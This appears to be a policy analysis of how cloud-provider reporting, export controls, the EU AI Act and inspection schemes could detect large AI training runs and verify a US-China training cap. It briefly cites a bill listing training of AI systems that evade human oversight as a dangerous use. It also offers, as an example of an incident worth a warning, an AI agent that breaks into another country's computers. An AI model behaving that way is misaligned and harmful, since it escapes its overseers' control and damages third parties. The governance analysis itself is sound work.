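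Pooling the providers' reports would help reveal a training run split among them if one company rented under its own name and every provider involved had to report. Officials could then add up the company's chip-hours and see that the total was enough to exceed the cap. If the developer used false identities, officials would first have to link the accounts. The inefficiency of distributed training helps officials, because the developer has to rent more chip-hours than it would in one place.

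But a large total does not prove that the company did a single large training run. Anthropic rents from both Amazon and Google, and its combined total would exceed any cap under discussion even if it only ran finished models for its customers. Officials would need the dates, what the customer said it was doing, and probably evidence of regular data exchanges between the sites to tell whether two rentals were parts of the same run. A pool of American reports would also omit rentals from foreign providers.

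In the scenarios Rahman simulated, pooling reports on cloud customers would reveal nothing, because the developer owns the machines. Rahman recommends registering chips from purchase to disposal, along with whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Rahman would also limit the memory of unregistered clusters, because large models need a lot of memory.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a more basic objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This argument would be strong if people could train leading models on ordinary office machines, but Rahman's simulations still use specialized chips, and more of them than a centralized run would. Export controls cover these chips, and Kryś and colleagues agree that such controls remain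 relevant.

### Rules that make developers report

A developer knows how much computation it used to train its own model, whether it owns the chips, rents them or uses several sites. Until President Trump revoked it, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs. Rahman notes that the threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

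In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, that would have made these reports routine. Every quarter, American companies and anyone else located in the United States would have reported clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second and training runs above 10²⁶ operations that they planned for the next six months. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey American industry, so the rule was not limited to foreign developers. A rule like this would cover large American runs whether the developer owned or rented the chips.

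Commerce does not appear to have issued this rule, although it was still on the department's agenda after the revocation.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One clause would have required operators of large clusters to check any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered. Operators would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut the work down. They would also have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. The clause made no exception for Americans, so it would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Red River. A later California law, SB 53, imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers who train models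 with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it has no similar customer check.

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest of these duties now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs well ahead, the notice can arrive before training ends. A developer that moves a model from one cloud to another must itself add up the computation done on both.

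The Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model for its own research may never have to notify anyone. It also exempts systems used only for military purposes, and its threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty. Like the American proposals, it relies on developers to report truthfully. Cloud records would provide an independent check on their figures.

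### One run in four settings

A training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed every threshold discussed here. On 110,000 H100s averaging 40 percent of their peak, it would take about 53 days. The table assumes that the two 2024 proposals had taken effect with the thresholds given above.

| Where the run takes place | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule | September 2024 proposal | EU AI Act |
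|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red River rents from an American cloud in Virginia | The provider reports it | No report | The provider reports the cluster, but not the run | Red River notifies if it brings the model to the EU market |
| A laboratory in Ohio uses its own site | No report | No report | The laboratory reports it in advance | The laboratory notifies on the same condition |
| A Chinese state data center trains a model for the government | No report | No report | No report | No notice |
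| Red River divides the run between clouds in Norway and Japan | No report | No report | No report | Red River notifies on the same condition |

Only the November 2026 rule and the EU AI Act are in force. If the developer kept the model to itself, no rule in the table would now require anyone to report the run in any of the four settings.

The January 2024 proposal would have required the provider in Virginia to file a report only if it knew, or had good reason to suspect, that Red River was training a model of this kind. The providers in Norway and Japan would each supply 55,000 H100s and see half of the operations. Even if both providers had been American, neither cluster would have been fast enough to meet the interim threshold in Executive Order 14110.

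If Tanjong were the customer in both Norway and Japan, each operator would provide about 73 times the computing power that the export threshold allows and would need a license. BIS would then have two applications naming the same parent company in Shenzhen, and could ask whether both rentals were for one model.

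## Can one reporting system serve both export enforcement and an agreement between rivals?

The same cloud records could help officials enforce export controls and verify an agreement between rivals, but the agreement also needs evidence that the other government can check for itself. BIS can refuse Tanjong Analytics a license because of a file that nobody in Beijing has seen. Under a training cap, each government would have to convince the other that none of its own developers had exceeded the limit.

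### Who wants customer checks, and why

The Americans pushing hardest for controls on cloud customers want to stay ahead of China. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025. Wyden called keeping the best chips from China and Russia "key to securing U.S. AI leadership and global economic competitiveness" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Two months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and three other supporters urged Senate leaders to pass the bill and protect America's "technological edge". They wrote that Chinese developers rent chips to train models for military and surveillance use, and that these models also compete with American ones for customers.

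FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls for a ban on this kind of access, a requirement that cloud providers adopt know-your-customer controls, and clear authority to enforce both. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would protect America's lead in the race for superintelligence, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

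Advocates of a halt don't want either country to win that race. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Two of the designs already described, which start from the chips and work back to the customer, would partly enforce such a limit on people who rent chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require a cloud customer to get approval before a large training run, and Shavit's scheme would require the customer to account for the run afterwards.

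Supporters of export controls and advocates of a halt share some worries. For example, McCormick and Wyden's bill lists training "systems that evade human oversight" among the dangerous uses of remote access. But the bill would apply only to customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so it would place no check on a laboratory in San Francisco training such a system.

Export enforcement and an agreement between rivals would also need some of the same files. ARI and the other signatories cite a Barron's report that Tencent, which cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had gained access to 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. If the chips are B200s, they amount to 45 times the export threshold, and at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed they would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 21 hours.

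Both officials would therefore ask Datasection who its customer is, how many chips it has and since when. The export official would share the answers with other American agencies and decide whether to grant a license. The treaty official would send them to a technical body that shares reports with both the United States and China, and would ask Red River Models and every American laboratory for the same information. BIS can fine a company that breaks export law, and the matter may end there, but nobody can fine a government that breaks a training cap, and the other side may decide to resume its own training.

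### Could one system grow out of the other?

An advocate of a training cap might support the November rule anyway, because a treaty would need staff and records that take years to build up. Data centers in Johor now have to trace their customers' owners and track how much computing power restricted-country customers can use across linked sites. In a few years, they will have the staff and software to do this, and BIS will have officials who can read the results. Extending those records to Red River would then take less work than starting from nothing.

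Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, makes a similar point about warnings of AI accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argues that before the US and China can agree on which incidents to tell each other about, both need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents.

Legal definitions could carry over too. The Senate bill defines "remote access", "cloud infrastructure service" and "foreign person of concern", as IAPS explains. A treaty's drafters could borrow the first two, but they would have to drop the third because a cap applies to everyone. They would also have to be careful with the House version, which appears to cover finished software as well as rented machines and might let BIS control who uses American AI models, a power that isn't necessary for a cap on training.

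Nuclear inspection grew in this way, from one supplier's conditions of sale to an international system in about fifteen years. In the 1950s the United States sold reactors and fuel on condition that it could check how the buyers used them. During the 1960s it handed many of those checks to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and after 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended inspection to nearly every country without nuclear weapons. But the buyers wanted the reactors and had agreed to the conditions, and the Soviet Union also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

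The January 2026 license policy in the Federal Register already calls for Chinese buyers of certain American chips to screen their remote users. If many companies bought chips on these terms, Chinese data centers would gain experience with customer checks that an American official helped design. Few seem to have done so so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that there was "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy with a license, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

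Export enforcement also teaches habits that operators would have to unlearn under a cap, which weakens the argument from habit. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney count 22 countries whose companies the November rule covers. After five years of looking for owners from those countries, a compliance officer in Johor will be good at spotting Selat Data's hidden parent but will have no practice in adding up Red River's FLOP. A government that hoped to negotiate a cap could easily avoid this by having operators keep usage records for every large customer from the start.

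Cooperation among allies is also less certain than it looks. Operators in Malaysia will answer a chip seller's questions because they need the chips, whether or not their government likes the rule. A treaty would need the Malaysian government to collect reports and admit inspectors. The November rule lists Malaysia among countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion, which makes it awkward to ask for that cooperation.

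### What China might do instead

Beijing objected both before and after BIS released the rule on November 16. On November 13, when American lawmakers and officials were reportedly preparing new limits on remote access, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had always opposed the abuse of export controls, according to *China opposes abuse of export controls amid reported new US chip restrictions* in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" on November 17. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

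In these statements, the spokespeople object to what they see as US interference in business between Chinese companies and companies in other countries, not to customer checks as such. An agreement that imposed the same checks on American customers and let Chinese inspectors read the results would answer part of that objection. But it would not make China trust files that American officials had collected for use against Chinese companies.

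The rule has not yet kept China from negotiating, which would be its critics' worst prediction. President Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, two days after the threat of countermeasures, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But a promise to cooperate is a much smaller concession than opening data centers to American inspectors. China could still retaliate, and the trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027.

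The Cold War suggests that rivals can restrict each other's technology and still agree to limit their weapons. From 1949 the United States and its allies controlled exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, yet in 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their long-range missiles. Each side verified that agreement by counting the other's missile silos with its own satellites, and export records were of little use. On this evidence, the November rule need not prevent a treaty, but it may not contribute much to one.

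A more practical danger is that successful export enforcement would leave less computing for a reporting system to cover. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, with smuggled chips adding another 7 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Much of the rented computing would have been in data centers whose owners depend on American chips and answer questions from American officials. If Chinese developers train at home on Chinese chips instead, no provider outside China will have billing records to report. Egan and Heim gave a similar reason for monitoring Chinese cloud customers before banning them.

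Investors seem to expect some of this. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 percent, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6 percent. One day's trading is weak evidence, since share prices reflect only investors' guesses about what will happen.

Supporters of the controls can reply that China would build its own chips anyway. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build up domestic chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the rule removes little visibility that the United States would otherwise have kept, and it leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for any kind of training. That argument is reasonable for a cap of 10²⁶ operations, but less convincing for the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴, which a developer can exceed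 with a few hundred H100s.

Export controls also make it risky for China to report honestly. If China signed a treaty and declared every AI chip in the country, the declaration would list the smuggled ones by site and serial number. American prosecutors could use that list to trace the sellers, and BIS could add the buyers to the Entity List. China would have good reason to leave those chips out, even if it intended to respect the cap.

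The treaty could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, and bar both governments from using declarations to enforce export controls. A Chinese official might not trust that ban, because an investigator who has seen a company's name in a declaration can look for other evidence against it. Some American supporters of export controls would surely object to the amnesty.

The controls might still be useful in bargaining. The United States could offer to license rentals in Johor for Chinese companies that accepted inspection, or loosen the limits as China opened its own data centers to inspectors. The Business Times describes a similar tacit bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. But people who support the controls to keep the United States ahead have little reason to give them up for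 inspections, and China might not trust a concession that the next president could withdraw.

### What a rival could check

Neither the Chinese nor the American government would trust the other's cloud reports. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, and American law lets the government order companies to keep some security matters secret. Either government could withhold a report or tell a provider what to put in it.

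The simplest check is to see whether a site's reports add up. Take a data center with 50,000 H100s that operates for 90 days:

50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours

Its reports list 80 million chip-hours for customers and 6.4 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 21.6 million unexplained, the same amount Tanjong used in the earlier example. At 40 percent of peak, that is enough for about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector would ask who used the chips during those hours.

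A careful government would make sure the numbers added up, for example by inventing a customer, assigning it the missing chip-hours and writing it an invoice. Checking the sum therefore catches only careless cheating, and only if inspectors have counted the chips themselves. The check is also too coarse to enforce a low cap. A discrepancy of one percent in 108 million chip-hours is 1.08 million, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 700,000.

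When a cloud provider's customer is abroad, the customer's records can help check the provider's report. If Red River rents from a company in Shanghai, Canada can compare Red River's invoice with the provider's report. Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records in the same way. The method doesn't help when a Chinese developer rents from a Chinese cloud, because one government controls both sets of records.

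Outsiders would then need evidence outside the reporting government's control. The table pairs some ways of cheating with checks from the proposals and experiments described earlier.

| What the government does | Outside check | Where the check may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a data center off its list | Satellite images, power-grid data and intelligence work | Small sites, since Scher and colleagues expect trouble below 100 H100s |
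| Hides chips at a known site | Random counts against a register that follows each chip from the factory | Chips sold before the register began, or made in secret |
| Gives a false purpose for the work | Power probes that inspectors control, and reruns of some declared work | Reinforcement learning, and disguises that nobody has tested on a large cluster |
| Understates the size of a run | Snapshots of the weights compared with the developer's transcript | Shavit's scheme still has unsolved technical problems |
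| Orders staff to keep quiet | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Staff whose families remain within the government's reach |

The probes and cameras need checking too. A Chinese operator may fear that an American probe copies its models, and an American inspector may fear that a Chinese probe always reports that the chips are running a chatbot. Inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the operator choose one to install and another to take apart. If the operator finds nothing suspicious in the one it takes apart, it has some reason to trust the one it installs. This doesn't require either side to trust the other, but it does take time and engineers.

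Customer reports would still save the inspectors work. With a list of customers, chips and dates, they can ask first about the accounts large enough to matter. A false list also contains specific claims they can disprove. If Northern Weather Services has no office and produces no forecasts, they have evidence that the report is false rather than just incomplete.

### Sharing reports the way financial investigators do

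Each country's financial-intelligence unit, such as FinCEN in the United States, receives reports of suspicious transactions from the country's banks. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, founded in 1995, and exchange information through a secure network. Each unit keeps its own database and shares information when another unit asks for it or when it thinks the other should know.

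A cloud version could help catch a developer who splits a run among shell companies. Suppose Tanjong's six companies from the earlier example each rent chips in a different country. A Norwegian provider reports that its customer cannot explain where its money comes from. Norway's office sends the customer's bank account number to the other five offices, and Singapore's office replies that Selat Data pays from the same account. The offices can then add up the chip-hours for all the companies they find, with each office having disclosed only a few facts about a few customers.

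Egmont members normally use the information they receive only for the agreed purpose, and they ask the sender before passing it to anyone else. That rule would be valuable under a training cap because Singapore, for example, might help look for a forbidden training run but refuse to help the United States enforce export controls. It could answer a request on the condition that the information not be used for export enforcement.

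The comparison fails when the government itself is hiding the training run. Tanjong deceives both the Norwegian and Singaporean offices, so both gain by cooperating. If the Singaporean government were secretly paying for the training, its office could say it had found nothing, and the Egmont Group has no inspectors to verify this. The group can suspend a member, as it did with Nigeria's unit in 2017 over its independence and its handling of confidential information. A suspended member loses access to other countries' information, but that would do little to deter a government determined to train a forbidden model. China's unit has also long stayed outside the group, although Hong Kong's and Taiwan's are members.

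### Sharing reports with inspectors

Nuclear inspections are designed on the assumption that a government may lie. A country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declaration using their own measurements, seals, cameras and samples.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency analyzed samples from the plant and found signs of several operations. North Korea refused their request to see two more sites, and it tested its first bomb in 2006. The inspectors had exposed the false report but could not force the government to stop. In Iraq, inspectors visited declared material throughout the 1980s but did not discover a secret weapons program until after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then asked countries to accept wider access,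 including to sites they had not declared.

Cloud reports could serve as the declaration, with inspectors checking them against the chips. That fits a cap between rivals much better than the Egmont model does. Inspectors can count chips almost as they count fuel rods, but they have a much harder time measuring how much training has already been done. Plutonium remains after a reactor makes it, and its chemistry reveals something of its history, whereas a chip's arithmetic leaves nothing behind. The finished model does remain, but its owner can copy it onto a drive and carry it out of the building.

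Small violations are hard to detect from the records of a large nuclear plant or data center. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, measurement errors of 1 percent can leave 80 kilograms unaccounted for, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore adds cameras and seals and keeps inspectors at such plants. An inspector would have similar trouble finding a training run of 10²⁴ operations in the records of a 50,000-chip data center.

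The greatest difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States and China keep their nuclear weapons. They allow the IAEA into civilian sites of their choosing but not into their weapons programs. An AI treaty would require them to accept at home the kind of inspection that they have mostly supported for other countries. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because each side sent its own inspectors to the other's bases. But those inspectors counted missiles in a few dozen places, and no private company's customers had a stake in what they saw.

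### Trade secrets and personal data

Under the draft treaty, an American developer would have to show its code and data to Chinese inspectors, and Red River would have to show its own to inspectors from both countries. Companies may resist these inspections more than the cap itself. Triolo thinks that even a modest channel for reporting accidents will last only if it protects sensitive information.

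The customer file is easier to share than the code, but the law also limits who can receive it. Directors' names, home addresses and login records are personal data, and European law restricts sending such data to countries with weaker protection. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. American export law keeps license applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest, so BIS could not simply forward Tanjong's application to an international body.

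Governments could avoid most of these problems by sending the treaty body less data. To find large runs, it needs the site, the type and number of chips, the dates, the estimated FLOP and a code for each customer. The home government can withhold the customer's name until an inspector has a reason to ask for it. That would satisfy many privacy lawyers and hide most business relationships, though a competitor could still guess the customer behind a very large rental, such as 100,000 chips in Texas.

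The code makes it harder to connect accounts, because Tanjong may be customer 4471 in Norway and customer 902 in Japan. Cryptographers have methods for comparing two lists so that each side learns only which entries match. These would work if Tanjong gave both providers the same company number, but not if it used two nominees. Investigators would then need the bank accounts and telephone numbers that the code was supposed to protect. A treaty could let them request those details only for accounts above a certain size, which is roughly how the Egmont units send each other specific questions.

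### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". China said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

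Bessent later described the agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said either country should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, and he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on November 11 by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 17, the day after BIS released its rule, officials still expected to hold the first session, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute over chips might affect it.

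The two presidents also agreed at Shenzhen that a human should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Bessent announced this on television, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. An unwritten understanding like this does not provide for reports or inspections.

These public accounts mention no limit on training and no exchange of cloud records. The experts whom VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to reach comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who signed the letter in favor of the Remote Access Security Act, thought the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relationship, though he said talking could help both governments understand the risks. There are obstacles in Washington as well as Beijing. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the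 United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

If the incident channel starts working, it may be the first place where the two governments exchange information about cloud customers. Triolo's example of an event worth a warning is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. If the agent ran on rented American machines, a Chinese official would first want to know who had rented them. If the data center was in Virginia, American officials would not learn the renter's identity through the November rule. They might learn it through the identification program in the 2024 proposal, if the customer was foreign.
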